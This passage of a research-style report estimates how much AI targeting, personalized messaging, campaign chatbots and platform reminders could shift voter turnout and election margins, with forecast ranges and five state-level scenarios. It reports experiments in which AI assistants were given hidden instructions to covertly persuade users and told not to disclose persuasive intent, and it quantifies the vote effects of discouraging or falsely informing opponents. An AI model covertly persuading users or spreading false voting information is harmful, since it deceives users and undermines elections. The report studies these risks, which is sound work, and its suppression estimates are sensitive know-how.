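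Researchers have tested attack adverts more often, because these are legal and campaigns run them anyway. An influential experiment from the 1990s found that they lowered turnout. According to the review in Cornwall and Kessler, most later studies did not, and a pooled analysis from 1999 found no clear effect. Attack adverts are usually meant to win votes rather than keep people at home, so these findings are only indirect evidence about messages meant to discourage voting.

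Better trials are unlikely. A successful test would stop some participants from voting, which could not be undone, and a test large enough to detect a small effect might change the election result. Some American states also make it a crime to deceive people out of voting. Researchers can still test ways to protect voters without deceiving anyone. Election officials could send warnings about false voting information to randomly chosen voters and, if a real deception followed, compare their turnout with that of voters who got no warning.

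### Ranges to use in forecasts

The figures below are assumptions about how much turnout falls among registered voters who actually see or hear the material.

| Conduct | Low | Central | High | Stress test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Discouraging opinion | 0 | 0.15 points | 0.3 points | 1.9 points |
| False information about how to vote | 0 | 1 point | 3 points | 7 points |

The high figure for discouragement is the fall in turnout among Trump leaners in the Acronym trial. The central figure is half that, because the trial's result could easily be due to chance and the research on attack adverts found no clear effect. The stress test assumes that the average difference in the 2016 Facebook study was wholly causal. The 17.3-point figure for the targeted group shouldn't appear in a forecast.

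False information gets a higher range because it can stop someone who fully intends to vote from voting. The central figure is close to the 1.2-point loss that older studies imply when a polling place actually moves. A false notice is worse for people who believe it, since it sends them somewhere they can't vote, but many recipients will ignore it or check. A cloned voice, as in the 2024 New Hampshire robocall, might persuade more of them. The high figure matches both the loss in San Francisco after the earthquake and the Canadian estimate if the calls had reached everyone. The stress test assumes the calls reached 44% of voters in the affected ridings.

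At the central estimates, false calls that reach 10% of a million registered voters would keep about 1,000 people at home, while discouraging adverts that reach all million would keep about 1,500 at home.

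## Estimating what better targeting and timing would add

The effects estimated so far are averages over everyone on a list. A sender can do better than the average if some people respond more than others and the sender can identify them. AI software might also find a better message or a better moment to send it.

### Uplift targeting

A turnout score estimates how likely a person is to vote, not how much a text would change that likelihood. Someone with a 95% chance of voting barely needs a reminder, and someone with a 5% chance will probably ignore it. Uplift targeting ranks people by their chance of voting with the text minus their chance without it.

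Nobody can observe this difference for a single person, who either gets the message or doesn't, so analysts estimate it from a randomized trial. They take people of similar age and voting history, compare turnout between those who got the message and those who didn't, and use the gap to predict how similar people will respond next time. Analysts can use machine learning to do this with many characteristics at once. Chance variation can easily make a group look responsive in these models, so careful analysts build the model on one part of the data and test it on another.

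Suppose a party can text 300,000 supporters, split equally between rare, occasional and regular voters. Suppose also that a text raises turnout by 0.5 percentage points among occasional voters and by 0.1 points in each of the other two groups.

| Who gets a text | Texts sent | Extra voters | Effect per text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random supporters | 100,000 | 233 | 0.23 points |
| Occasional voters only | 100,000 | 500 | 0.50 points |
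| All supporters | 300,000 | 700 | 0.23 points |

If the party can afford only 100,000 texts, sending them to occasional voters roughly doubles the number of extra votes. But if texts are free, texting all its supporters adds another 200 votes. The only supporters worth leaving out are those who might complain or whom a text would make less likely to vote.

Texting only one party's supporters can turn extra turnout into a net gain for that party. Suppose the other party also has 300,000 supporters, who would respond in the same way. Texting all 600,000 people produces 1,400 extra voters but no net gain for either party. Texting only the first party's supporters produces 700 extra voters, and if 90% of them favour that party, it gains a net 560 votes. For a platform that pays nothing per prompt, as in Zittrain's story, nearly all the value of targeting comes from knowing which party people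 support. AI makes messages cheaper to write and send, so more senders may be in that position.

### Who responds

Reminders mostly affect people who are undecided about whether to vote. Arceneaux and Nickerson (2009), in *Who Is Mobilized to Vote?*, re-analysed 11 trials of door-to-door canvassing and proposed that which people are undecided depends on the election. In a quiet local contest, even fairly regular voters may be undecided. In a presidential race, those voters have already decided to vote, and the people still undecided are those who often stay home. The trials fit this account, since canvassing was better at bringing out unlikely voters in prominent elections than in quiet ones.

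Enos and Fowler (2014) describe their larger analysis, with Lynn Vavreck, of 24 experiments covering 1.2 million voters. On average, visits, letters and calls had more effect on people who were already more likely to vote. The Michigan letter showing neighbours' voting records raised turnout by only about 2 points among the least likely voters, but by nearly 12 among much likelier ones. This is consistent with Arceneaux and Nickerson, because only 30% of the control group voted in the Michigan primary, so many people with above-average scores were still far from certain to vote.

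The Michigan letter is also an extreme case. An earlier version of the analysis pooled 26 messages with an average effect of about 3.3 points. The effect rose by only 0.4 points for each standard deviation in people's likelihood of voting. If most messages are like that, turnout scores alone can't improve a contact list much.

A model trained on one election may also rank people badly in the next. Mann and Haenschen complain that mobilization research only sporadically accounts for how much attention an election gets. Someone who trained a model on a local primary and used it in a presidential race could contact regular voters who no longer need a reminder.

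### What selection has gained in practice

Several researchers have used data from real trials to estimate how much a sender would gain by choosing the most responsive people instead of choosing at random. The estimates vary a lot.

Imai and Strauss (2011) report the largest gain in *Estimation of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects from Randomized Experiments*. They used a 2006 trial in which a text sent the day before the election raised turnout by 3.0 points among about 8,000 newly registered people. If a sender could text only 10% of them, choosing by estimated effect would add more than three times as many voters as choosing at random. If the sender could text everyone, targeting would add no voters, because they found no group that was better left out.

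The threefold gain is uncertain because it comes from only about 800 people, half of whom got the text. It implies an effect of at least 9 points among this chosen tenth, but an estimate from so few people has a standard error of about 3.5 points. The true effect on them might therefore be no larger than the average effect of 3.0 points.

Imai and Strauss also tried the method on the much larger Michigan trial, where it barely helped. Guan, Fujita and colleagues did somewhat better with the same trial in *Denoised IPW-Lasso for Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Estimation in Randomized Experiments* (2025). They trained their model on about 172,000 people, compared with 20,000 for Imai and Strauss, and studied only the letter with the neighbours' records. Sending it to the half of a test group selected by the model would produce an estimated 2,742 extra voters, compared with 2,333 for a random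 half, a gain of 17.5%. The most responsive people had voted in three or four of the previous five elections. Those who had voted in all five responded much less, and older people responded more than younger ones.

The most useful study of reminders is about financial aid rather than voting. In *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2023) studied texts and emails that reminded more than 53,000 New York college students to renew their aid applications. In 2017 the reminders raised the share of students who met the priority deadline by 6.4 percentage points, from 37%. Nudging only the best-chosen half of students would have achieved about 75% of the benefit of nudging everyone, or 1.5 times the benefit of nudging a random half.

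The best targets were students with a middling chance of applying anyway. Targeting the students least likely to apply, who might seem to need a reminder most, worked very badly. Targeting with a simple model based on each student's predicted chance of applying worked much better than using a flexible machine-learning model to estimate the nudge's effects directly. The simple model assumes that a nudge which moves someone from a 50% to a 51% chance would move someone at 90% by only about 0.4 points. If voting works the same way, a campaign can get much of the gain from targeting by using an ordinary turnout score, and more advanced AI may add little.

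| Trial | Share contacted | Effect per contact, relative to random choice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Texts to new voters (Imai and Strauss) | 10% | More than 3 times, very uncertain |
| Four Michigan letters (Imai and Strauss) | Various | About the same |
| Michigan neighbours letter (Guan and colleagues) | 50% | 1.2 times |
| Student aid reminders (Athey and colleagues) | 50% | 1.5 times |
| Online adverts (Guan and colleagues) | 50% | 1.8 times |

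The last row comes from a commercial dataset that measured visits to a website. Guan and colleagues estimate that showing adverts to the best half of users would capture 91% of the extra visits. Advertisers can use data on people's online behaviour to predict who might visit a site, but a voter file doesn't contain that data. A platform might therefore do better than a campaign at finding responsive voters, though a vote is much rarer than a click and harder to learn from.

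All of these figures overstate what AI would add to a real campaign, because campaigns already use voting history to skip people who always vote and people who never do, rather than choosing people at random.

### How well a sender knows each person's side

Support scores are much harder to check than turnout scores, because voter files show whether people voted but not for whom. Researchers have to rely on surveys, as Imai and Strauss point out. Precinct results can show whether the scores were right on average in a neighbourhood, but not which residents' scores were wrong.

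The best evidence is still the comparison by Igielnik and colleagues, which found that the modelled party matched what people told Pew in 67% of cases. This is an indirect test, because party and vote aren't the same thing. The 67% is also an average over everyone in the files, so a sender who contacts only registered Democrats or Republicans, in states that record party, should do considerably better.

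Better support scores could be worth more than better uplift scores. Raising q from 0.67 to 0.9 makes each extra voter worth 2.4 times as many net votes. None of the large trials in the table found a gain that large from choosing responsive people. An analyst should account for better support scores by raising q and leave them out of any multiplier for AI, to avoid counting the same improvement twice.

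Misjudging voters can make a campaign backfire. In Pennsylvania in 2006, a liberal group endorsed two Democratic candidates for the state House and canvassed voters it thought it could persuade. The visits seem to have brought out Republicans instead, perhaps because they learned from the endorsement which candidate to oppose.

Imai and Strauss used the results to work out which visits by the group would have helped the Republicans most. Visiting the best 10% of voters raised the estimated chance of a Republican win about as much as visiting a random 70%. However, their model used survey answers about people's party, Senate vote and views on abortion. A campaign can't get most of this from a voter file, but a platform or an AI assistant might learn it from what users write.

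### Adverts aimed at particular groups

*The Conditional Effects of Microtargeted Facebook Advertisements on Voter Turnout* (Haenschen, 2023) tested targeted adverts on 871,479 people in Texas during the 2018 midterms and found no detectable effect on turnout overall. If microtargeting worked as well as its sellers claim, the trial should have found a large effect.

The adverts came from Progress Texas, a left-leaning group, and ran for seven weeks. Each person was assigned adverts on one of four issues: abortion rights, health care, immigration or gun control. In an interview for News@Northeastern's *Do Facebook ads win elections?* (2022), Haenschen said that only the abortion-rights adverts raised turnout, and only among women in competitive congressional districts.

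That may be a real effect, since abortion was a prominent issue in Texas and banner adverts in a Dallas city election had also worked only in competitive districts. But four issues, two kinds of district and two sexes make 16 combinations. Testing all 16 at the usual 5% level would give a better than even chance of at least one significant result even if none of the adverts had an effect. The campaign also showed only about three adverts per person, compared with 754 in the Acronym trial.

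*Politics in the Facebook Era*, a study of the 2016 presidential election, reports stronger effects. It uses the daily price of reaching different audiences on Facebook to estimate how heavily campaigns targeted them, and finds that targeted adverts lowered turnout among liberals. But campaigns didn't assign the adverts at random, and prices also rise when shops want to reach the same people. Campaigns may also have spent most on groups whose turnout was about to change anyway. The findings justify running better trials, but they aren't a good basis for a multiplier.

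### Personalized wording

Language models can write a different message for every voter at almost no cost, but the best recent test suggests that tailoring messages this way adds little. *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion* (Petrova, 2026) describes two experiments by Lisa Argyle and colleagues with nearly 3,700 American adults. An AI model argued against each person's view on immigration or what schools should teach. Some people read a single general argument, some read one tailored to their demographic details, and others had a conversation with the model.

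People moved about 2.5 to 4 percentage points towards the opposing view on average, and the tailored messages did no better than the general one. The researchers checked that every version contained the same facts and claims, so the result shows that tailoring the presentation doesn't help much. It doesn't show whether a model could gain more by choosing a different argument for each person. The experiments measured opinions, so they are only indirect evidence about turnout.

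A voting reminder has even less to personalize. The useful facts are the date and the polling place, which campaigns have been able to insert automatically for years.

### When to send a message

Timing might matter more than wording if people mean to vote and forget. Shaw, Dun and Heise (2022), in *Mobilizing Peripheral Partisan Voters*, tested texts, visits, letters and calls on evangelical Christians with a middling likelihood of voting in three California districts in 2018. Texts raised turnout, as did other kinds of contact followed by a text in late October. Visits on their own did little. This fits the idea that a timely reminder is enough for people already inclined to vote. But the trial covered only one religious group in three close races, and it can't show that people with a middling likelihood of voting respond more than others because it included no one else.

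*When Does Increasing Mobilization Effort Increase Turnout?* describes an experiment in which a reminder call raised turnout by 1.2 percentage points among people whom callers had already reached once. Software could easily call back the people who answered the first time.

These are sensible uses of timing, but campaigns don't need AI for them. In the Danish text trial, messages sent before Election Day worked better than messages sent on the day, and any campaign can apply that finding to its whole list. AI would add something only if the best time varied a lot from person to person and the software could learn each person's. No trial described here has shown that much variation or that software can learn it.

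### Why it is hard to learn during a campaign

An adaptive experiment tests messages during a campaign to find the best one. The software sends several messages to equal random groups, checks the results, and sends the leading message to more of the next batch of people. It still sends the others to some people in case the early leader was just lucky. News sites can test headlines this way because they see within minutes which ones people click.

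Turnout is a much worse outcome to learn from. Distinguishing a message that raises turnout by 0.3 percentage points from one that raises it by 0.4 takes about 3.9 million people per message at 50% turnout, using the 2.8 rule. If past voting explained half of the variation in who votes, adjusting for it would reduce the requirement to about 2 million per message, still far more people than most campaigns can contact.

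The reward for finding the better message is also modest. Suppose a sender has 10 million supporters to text and doesn't know which of these two messages is better:

- Picking one message blindly gives 35,000 extra voters on average.
- Testing each on 3.9 million people, then sending the winner to the remaining 2.2 million, gives about 36,000.
- Knowing the better message from the start gives 40,000.

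The test improves the result by about 3%, and even perfect knowledge would improve it by only 14%. An adaptive experiment could improve on the fixed test by moving people to the better message sooner, but it would need data on who had voted.

A campaign usually can't use turnout results to improve its targeting and timing during the same election, because final turnout is known only afterward. Those results can help only in the next election, when different people may be undecided about whether to vote.

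Records of who has voted early arrive sooner, but they can be misleading. Early-vote counts would have overstated the effects of Vote.org's early-voting texts and of Acronym's adverts, so software designed to maximize early votes could have chosen the wrong message. Clicks arrive even faster, but they predicted turnout poorly on Facebook in 2010.

Learning whom to contact takes a lot of data too. In the example with three groups of supporters, contact raises turnout by 0.5 points among occasional voters and by only 0.1 among regular voters. Detecting that difference would take a trial of about 2 million people, half from each of those two groups.

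A large platform has enough users for such tests and could apply what it learns in one election to the next. It would still need to match users to voter files, as Facebook did in 2010 and 2012. Without those records, it would be optimizing for clicks or for whether users say they voted.

### A multiplier for AI optimization

The multiplier below applies to a message's average effect on turnout. It compares AI optimization with a competent campaign that already uses voting history and a reasonable message. The values are judgements based on the evidence above.

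| Source of improvement | Low | Central | High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Choosing the most responsive half of a list | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Choosing the message and the time | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Both together | 1.0 | 1.2 | 2.0 |

The central value for choosing whom to nudge is a little over half the gain in the Michigan reanalysis, because campaigns already avoid the least responsive voters. The high value would apply if voters were as predictable as the students and current practice were no better than chance. For messages, the central value is close to what a sender would gain from knowing that one text raised turnout by 0.4 points and another by 0.3. The high value is based on larger differences between messages, which the text trials showed signs of but were too noisy to establish.

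A text that normally raises turnout by 0.25 percentage points would raise it by 0.3 points among the people chosen with the central multiplier, and by 0.5 points with the high one. If the sender contacts everyone on one side, only the row for message and time applies, so texting one million supporters would produce about 2,750 extra voters instead of 2,500.

For messages meant to keep people at home, 1.0 is the best starting value. Software has no large trials from which to learn who would stay home, so a higher value needs evidence that the sender has run its own tests.

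Several things would justify a multiplier above 1.2 for reminders. Targeting helps more when a sender can contact only a small part of its list. It also helps more when the sender can see what people have said about their plans to vote, which voter files don't record but an AI assistant might know. The strongest reason would be evidence that a platform had matched millions of users to voter files over several elections and trained its system on who voted.

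## Estimating what an AI that talks with voters would add

Campaign trials have long found that a conversation with a person raises turnout far more than a text does, but campaigns never have enough people to talk to every voter. A language model can talk with thousands of voters at once. How many votes this adds depends on how much one conversation raises turnout and how many voters have one. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) divides persuasion into much the same two steps, getting people to engage with a chatbot and getting them to accept what it argues. Two large experiments from 2026 seem to contradict each other, mainly because one paid people to have a persuasive conversation and the other waited for the subject to come up.

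### Signing a petition

In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models try to get 14,779 UK adults to sign real petitions, on subjects from nuclear disarmament to the treatment of pigs. The typed conversations lasted seven minutes on average, and the researchers told the models not to reveal that they were trying to persuade. A control group chatted with a model about a neutral topic such as recycling. Afterwards, anyone willing to sign could go to a separate website and enter their name and email address. The researchers counted as signers only those who completed every step.

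The persuasive conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second. The second study compared eight strategies, all of which worked. Giving people facts about the issue added 16.2 points, helping them plan when, where and how they would act added 21.2, and letting the model mix all the strategies added 23.7.

The conversations also changed people's opinions of the petitions, but the versions that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Hackenburg and colleagues found no significant correlation between the two effects across the 15 versions of the conversation in the first study or the eight strategies in the second. With so few versions, however, only a large correlation would have been significant (above about 0.5 with 15 and about 0.7 with eight). The result for facts is more convincing. In the first study, telling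 the model to use facts about the issue had almost three times the effect of other instructions on opinions, but no more effect on signing. In the second, it was among the best strategies for changing opinions and the worst for getting signatures.

Opinions changed mostly among people who didn't already support the petition, while signing rose mostly among people who did. This makes the experiment relevant to turnout, since a partisan sender wants its supporters to act and doesn't need to change their minds. It also means that the many experiments on how well chatbots change opinions are a poor guide to how well chatbots would get people to vote.

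Even so, neither 12.8 nor 19.7 points is a reasonable estimate of a turnout effect, because signing a petition is much easier than voting. Participants could sign within a minute, on the device they were already using, while they were still being paid to take part. Voting usually happens days after a conversation, requires registration, and takes a trip or a completed ballot. A conversation also has less room to raise turnout, because most people who like the idea of voting in a general election will vote anyway, whereas few people have already signed any given petition.

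The effect was much smaller on a duller task in the first study. Participants could click up to 100 times to raise money for the organization behind the petition, and the persuasive conversation added only 2.3 clicks on average. This increase was no longer statistically significant when the child poverty petition was excluded.

### Eight weeks with a covertly persuasive assistant

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion by an assistant that people used for their own purposes. They built an assistant similar to ChatGPT and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group of 1,422 people had an assistant with hidden instructions to argue against their view of universal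 basic income, a policy of regular, unconditional cash payments to everyone. The instructions limited it to arguing briefly, at most once per conversation, and only when the subject fitted naturally. The other two groups had an ordinary assistant, and at the end one of them, with 632 people, had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

The researchers chose basic income because few Americans have firm opinions about it and everyday questions about work and money provide chances to mention it. Effects are in standard deviations, which measure how much people's answers vary. On the five-point scale, the covert effect is 0.05 points and the open effect is 0.49.

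| | Eight weeks of covert remarks | One open conversation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Change in views | 0.034 standard deviations | 0.36 standard deviations |
| Change in a hypothetical ballot on the policy | 1 point (interval −1.6 to 3.7) | 21 points (16.9 to 24.9) |
| Median length of the sentences naming the policy | 54 words per conversation | 212 words |
| Increase in the feeling that the assistant was trying to persuade | 0.13 standard deviations | 1.55 standard deviations |

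The assistant rarely had a chance to make its case. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had encountered the subject. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and put suggested topics about money and the economy on the home page, which raised the share to 60% by the end. Other political subjects would have given the assistant fewer chances, since immigration came up in 0.3% of conversations and abortion in 0.04%, compared with 1.8% for economic problems.

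Scarce openings explain only part of the tenfold gap. A sentence or two in a conversation about something else also isn't very persuasive. Velez and colleagues estimate that the effect on people who actually encountered the arguments was 0.068 standard deviations, which is twice the average for the whole group but only about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. People whose earlier conversations had suggested more openings encountered the arguments more than twice as often as those with the fewest, but their views changed no more.

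Users of the persuasive assistant agreed slightly more than users of the ordinary one that it was biased and was trying to persuade them, by a little over a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. They were also less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Their trust in the assistant and the number of messages they sent did not detectably fall. The consent form had warned all participants that they might see persuasive material, so people who had not been warned might notice less.

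The experiment measured opinions, and the petition studies suggest that opinions are a poor guide to action. So the 0.034 figure is good evidence against covert persuasion by an assistant, but it doesn't show that an assistant would fail to change turnout. The shortage of openings applies to both persuasion and turnout.

### Whether a reminder avoids the shortage of openings

On election day, an AI company could put a reminder to vote at the top of the screen for everyone who opened its assistant, as Facebook did with its feed. It would not have to wait for users to bring up the election. The change to the news digest and home page in the basic-income experiment shows how much faster a company can reach people this way.

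A reminder also doesn't have to change anyone's opinion, and it arrives when people can act on it. The effect of covert remarks may wear off quickly. Among participants whose conversations had given the assistant an opening for such a remark in the 24 hours before the final survey, the estimated effect was 0.099 standard deviations, about three times the average. Velez and colleagues warn against treating this as causal, because people's use of the assistant determined who was in the group. If the effect does fade quickly, that would be a serious problem for persuasion that starts in August but a minor one for a reminder on election day.

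A reminder therefore avoids the limit, but only because it involves no conversation. It is effectively a banner, and the best guess is that it would raise turnout about as much as a text or Facebook's banner, by roughly 0.25 to 0.35 percentage points among registered voters who open the assistant that day.

An assistant could go a little further and mention the election when someone asks for help planning their schedule for that day. Such requests are probably more common than questions about basic income, but nobody has measured how often they arise or tested whether mentioning the election would affect turnout.

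Keeping people from voting is harder than getting them to vote. An assistant that told users, unprompted, that voting is pointless or gave them the wrong election date would look strange and leave a record on their screens. Waiting for users to ask about the election would attract less suspicion, but it would again limit the assistant to the few conversations in which they ask.

### Experiments that looked at turnout

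No published trial appears to have used voter files to measure how talking with a modern language model, by text or phone, affects turnout. The closest evidence comes from an older and much simpler chatbot. *Can Conversing with a Computer Increase Turnout?* (Mann 2020) analysed an experiment by Resistbot, a service that people text to send messages to their representatives in Congress. Reminding its users to vote and telling them where and when raised turnout by 1.8 percentage points in a 2019 election. Resistbot's unpublished experiments in 2018 found smaller but significant increases.

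The 1.8-point estimate is useful for a reminder from an assistant people already use, but it probably overstates the effect in a general election. It came from an off-year contest, and people who use a chatbot to write to Congress are unusually interested in politics. Mann also received data and a small payment from Resistbot, though the company had no right to review the article.

Researchers have also tested AI voter guides, mostly measuring what people say about voting. Ash, Galletta and Opocher recruited 1,463 California voters for *BallotBot* before the November 2024 election. A random half could question a chatbot about a ballot measure, and the rest got the official voter guide that the chatbot drew on. The chatbot improved accuracy on detailed questions by 18% and made people much more likely to read about other measures. It had no significant effect on whether they said they had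 voted.

That result doesn't rule out a useful effect. If about three-quarters of participants voted, the smallest effect the study could detect was roughly 6 percentage points, about twice the effect a canvasser's visit has on the people it reaches in a big election. The comparison was also with another source of information rather than with no information.

Two other projects found different effects of such guides on people's intention to vote. In an experiment with 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas, people who used an AI guide based on nonpartisan Ballotpedia data reported a stronger intention to vote than people who used their preferred source, according to Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters*. Macdonald (2026) reports for the University of Toronto that Semra Sevi and colleagues offered a chatbot to nearly 2,900 unaffiliated voters under 35 and found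 little effect on party preference or voting intention. Users' knowledge of where the parties stood did improve, by about 13 points on the issues they cared about. Neither project shows who voted, and people say they will vote much more often than they do.

The nearest evidence on AI phone calls comes from calls without AI. Kling and Stratmann found that ordinary recorded calls in a partisan campaign added three votes per thousand people called in the 2014 midterms, whereas earlier trials in big elections had found an average effect of zero. A call that can answer questions might do better. In Ha and Karlan's 2004 experiment in North Carolina and Missouri, voters randomly assigned a live call with an interactive script were more likely to vote than those assigned one with a standard script. But the callers were human, and people may hang up sooner on a machine.

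### Campaign chatbots in 2026

Campaigns used conversational AI in the 2026 midterms mostly to answer replies to their texts. According to NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026), one supplier, Convos, had worked with ten campaigns in 2025 and was aiming for more than 100 in 2026. By July it had about half that many. Experts told NPR that Republicans were adopting AI faster than Democrats. In late October, CBS News described software that could hold thousands of conversations a day, record what voters cared about and in some cases try to change their minds. Much of this work was therefore closer to market research or persuasion than to getting people to vote.

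The best public figures on reach come from Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April. A group supporting the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor, used Convos to text more than 1.1 million voters it had identified as undecided, and just over 10,000 (about 0.9%) replied, Wisconsin Public Radio reported in *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026). The message said it came from a virtual assistant, which may have put some people off. Taylor won easily, but the group published no comparison with voters it hadn't texted, so her win isn't evidence that the conversations worked.

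Another supplier, Vector Political, told NPR that 5% to 10% of people respond to its texts and that 10% to 20% of those exchange ten or more messages. That means 0.5% to 2% of recipients exchange at least ten messages. Vector's totals, about one conversation per hundred texts, fall within that range. Vector's reply rate is several times higher than Wisconsin's, perhaps because the lists differed or because a seller has reason to quote its better results.

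Many voters dislike the idea of such contact. In a 2026 poll described in the newsletter Anchor Change, 43% of voters found it acceptable for campaigns to use AI to analyse voter data, but only 26% found it acceptable for campaigns to target voters with personalized messages. A woman in Cleveland told NPR that getting up to five political texts a day made her "super, super annoyed". She said that even with an AI, she would have no idea who was on the other side. Vector said its clients were reluctant to go public, partly because they didn't know how voters would react.

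Dislike of AI matters mainly because it limits how many people will talk to a campaign's bot, and disclosing that it is a bot may lower that number further. This evidence doesn't show that annoyance keeps people from voting. Nor does a low reply rate prove that people object to AI, since they also ignore texts written by humans.

Chatbots can also mislead people by accident. Bayar (2026) warns in *Political Campaigns Are Using Generative AI for Conversations with Voters* that voters may receive false information or promises the campaign doesn't endorse. If a campaign's bot gives a supporter the wrong polling place, the campaign could lose that person's vote.

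### How much a conversation adds and how many voters have one

More voters start conversations with AI themselves than answer a campaign's text. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) describes Americans routinely asking AI platforms how to register and where to vote. Some also ask for political advice. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a liberal voter who asked Claude how to help stop a Republican in the Los Angeles mayoral primary, and Claude recommended the incumbent.

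Stanford Impact Labs cites recent surveys in which 10% to 15% of Americans used chatbots to learn about elections. This is compatible with usage data in which few conversations are about elections. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis which found that elections or voting came up in only about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026. On Velez and colleagues' own platform, 0.7% of conversations concerned the midterms, but participants had so many conversations that this came to about one midterm conversation for every two people. Some people surely had several, so far fewer than half had any.

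The ranges below are assumptions for a general election. The effect is the increase in turnout among registered voters who have the conversation, not counting any increase from a text that started it.

| | Low | Central | High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Effect per conversation | 0 | 0.7 points | 2.3 points |
| Share of people texted by a campaign who have one | 0.5% | 1% | 5% |
| Share of registered voters who discuss the election with one company's assistant | 1% | 5% | 15% |

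The central effect is close to two earlier estimates for high-salience elections: 0.74 points for people reached by a paid caller and 0.68 points for texts to people who had signed up to hear from the sender. The high value assumes an AI is as effective as a volunteer caller. The central share for an assistant assumes one company has about half of the roughly 10% who ask chatbots about elections, and the high share assumes it has the whole 15%. The effect on these users could easily be lower, because people who bring up an election are more likely to be planning to vote already.

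At the central values, a campaign that texts one million people would have 10,000 conversations, which would add about 70 voters. The opening text would add about 2,500. Even with both high values, the conversations would add 1,150 voters, less than half as many as the text. A company whose assistant discusses the election with 5% of one million registered voters would add about 350 voters, or 3,450 with both high values.

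An analyst should apply the same shares to the effects already estimated for an assistant that discourages or misinforms the people who ask it about voting. At a 5% share, discouragement would stop about 75 people in a million from voting, and false information would stop about 500.

A trial could replace the 0.7-point estimate with a measurement. If the trial randomized whom to text, it would need about 800 million people in each group to detect what the conversations added, because only 1% of recipients would have one. It would be better to wait until people reply, then randomly give half of them an AI conversation and half a short standard answer. That would take about 80,000 people in each group at 50% turnout. The Wisconsin campaign had only about 10,000 replies, so several campaigns would have to pool their data, or an AI company would have to run the trial with its own users.

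## Turning turnout effects into votes and results

The five scenarios below apply the net-votes rule to the estimated turnout effects in an invented state where 4 million people vote and the two parties are about equally strong. North Carolina is a similar size, with more than 4.2 million people, or 53.8% of registered voters, voting in November (Eastwood, 2026, *N.C. Officials Certify Election Results*). At North Carolina's turnout rate, the invented state would have about 7.4 million registered voters, or 3.7 million on each side.

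### Five scenarios

| Scenario | People | Effect on turnout (points) | q | Net votes | Share of votes cast (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A campaign texts its supporters | 1.5 million | +0.25 | 0.9 | 3,000 | 0.08 |
| A platform reminds one side's likely supporters | 2 million | +0.39 | 0.85 | 5,460 | 0.14 |
| Adverts encourage one side and discourage the other | 1 million on each side | +0.4 and −0.3 | Everyone as expected | At most 7,000 | 0.18 |
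| A platform distracts opponents (stress test) | 2 million | −1.0 | 0.15 | 14,000 | 0.35 |
| An AI assistant talks with supporters | 100,000 | +0.7 | 0.9 | 560 | 0.01 |

The evidence is strongest for the texts, whose estimated effect comes from the Vote.org trial in the section on direct messages. They would bring out 3,750 more voters, 3,375 who favour the campaign's side and 375 who favour the other. At 22 cents per person texted, the programme would cost about $330,000.

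The platform reminder example applies numbers to Zittrain's story. The 0.39-point effect is Facebook's 2010 result, from the section on social platforms, and is probably a little high. The 2012 estimate of 0.24 points would give 3,360 net votes. The q of 0.85 is an assumption about how well a platform can guess people's politics.

The adverts would yield at most 7,000 net votes, and only if everyone they encouraged supported the sender and everyone they discouraged supported the opponent. Support scores from the Acronym trial, the source of the turnout effects used here, suggest that about 35% of each group was on the other side. With 65% on the expected side (q = 0.65), the adverts would yield 2,100 net votes at a cost of $10.4 million.

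A single state may not have enough of these people. The trial's two groups totaled about 1.04 million people, drawn from 31 million registered voters in five states, although the analysis left out everyone over 55. A state with a quarter as many voters is unlikely to have two million. A sender could reach that number by adding people with scores nearer 50, but Aggarwal and colleagues found no detectable effect on them.

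The distraction figure is an upper bound, not a forecast. It uses the stress-test value from the section on distraction, which would keep 17,000 opponents and 3,000 supporters at home, a net effect of 14,000 votes. The central estimate of 0.1 points gives 1,400 net votes. A more extreme bound of 2 points would give 28,000, but the feed would then have to reduce turnout almost as much as a patron-saint fiesta does in a Mexican town.

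Conversations produce the fewest votes because so few people have them. At the central estimate of 0.7 points from the section on AI conversations, 100,000 conversations add 700 voters. An effect of 2.5 points, slightly above the highest value used there, would add 2,500 voters, or 2,000 net votes. A campaign would struggle to hold 100,000 conversations. If 1% of the people it texts start one, it would need to text 10 million supporters, more than the state's entire electorate. A popular assistant could reach that number if it talked with 5% of the 3.7 million supporters, or 185,000 people.

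### Adding AI optimization and spillover

In the central estimate from the section on targeting and timing, AI multiplies the normal effect by 1.2, or by 1.1 if the sender contacts everyone on its list. If the campaign has phone numbers for 1.5 million supporters and texts them all, AI raises its gain from 3,000 net votes to 3,300. If it instead picks the best 1.5 million out of 3 million, it gains 3,600, or 6,000 with the high multiplier of 2.0.

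The platform reminds every likely supporter it can identify, so its effect is also multiplied by only 1.1, which gives about 6,000 net votes. The adverts and the distraction get no multiplier, for lack of trials to learn from. The conversations get none either, because the assistant already tailors what it says to each person.

Spillover could add more than AI does. Suppose each person the campaign texts lives with one other registered voter, whose turnout rises by the 0.15 points estimated in Sweden. That would add 2,250 voters and, with an assumed q of 0.7 for housemates, 900 net votes for the campaign.

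Spillover estimates for the platform are much larger and much less certain. The 2012 Facebook experiment implied two indirect votes for every direct one, and the 2010 experiment implied 4.7. If q is 0.65 among close friends, the reminder would gain about 10,100 net votes in total at the lower ratio and 16,400 at the higher one. Both totals are too high for a single state because some close friends vote in other states.

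### Which inputs matter most

Changing one input at a time, while holding the others at their original values, shows where the uncertainty in the platform scenario comes from.

| Input | Range tried | Net votes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People reminded | 1 million to 3 million | 2,730 to 8,190 |
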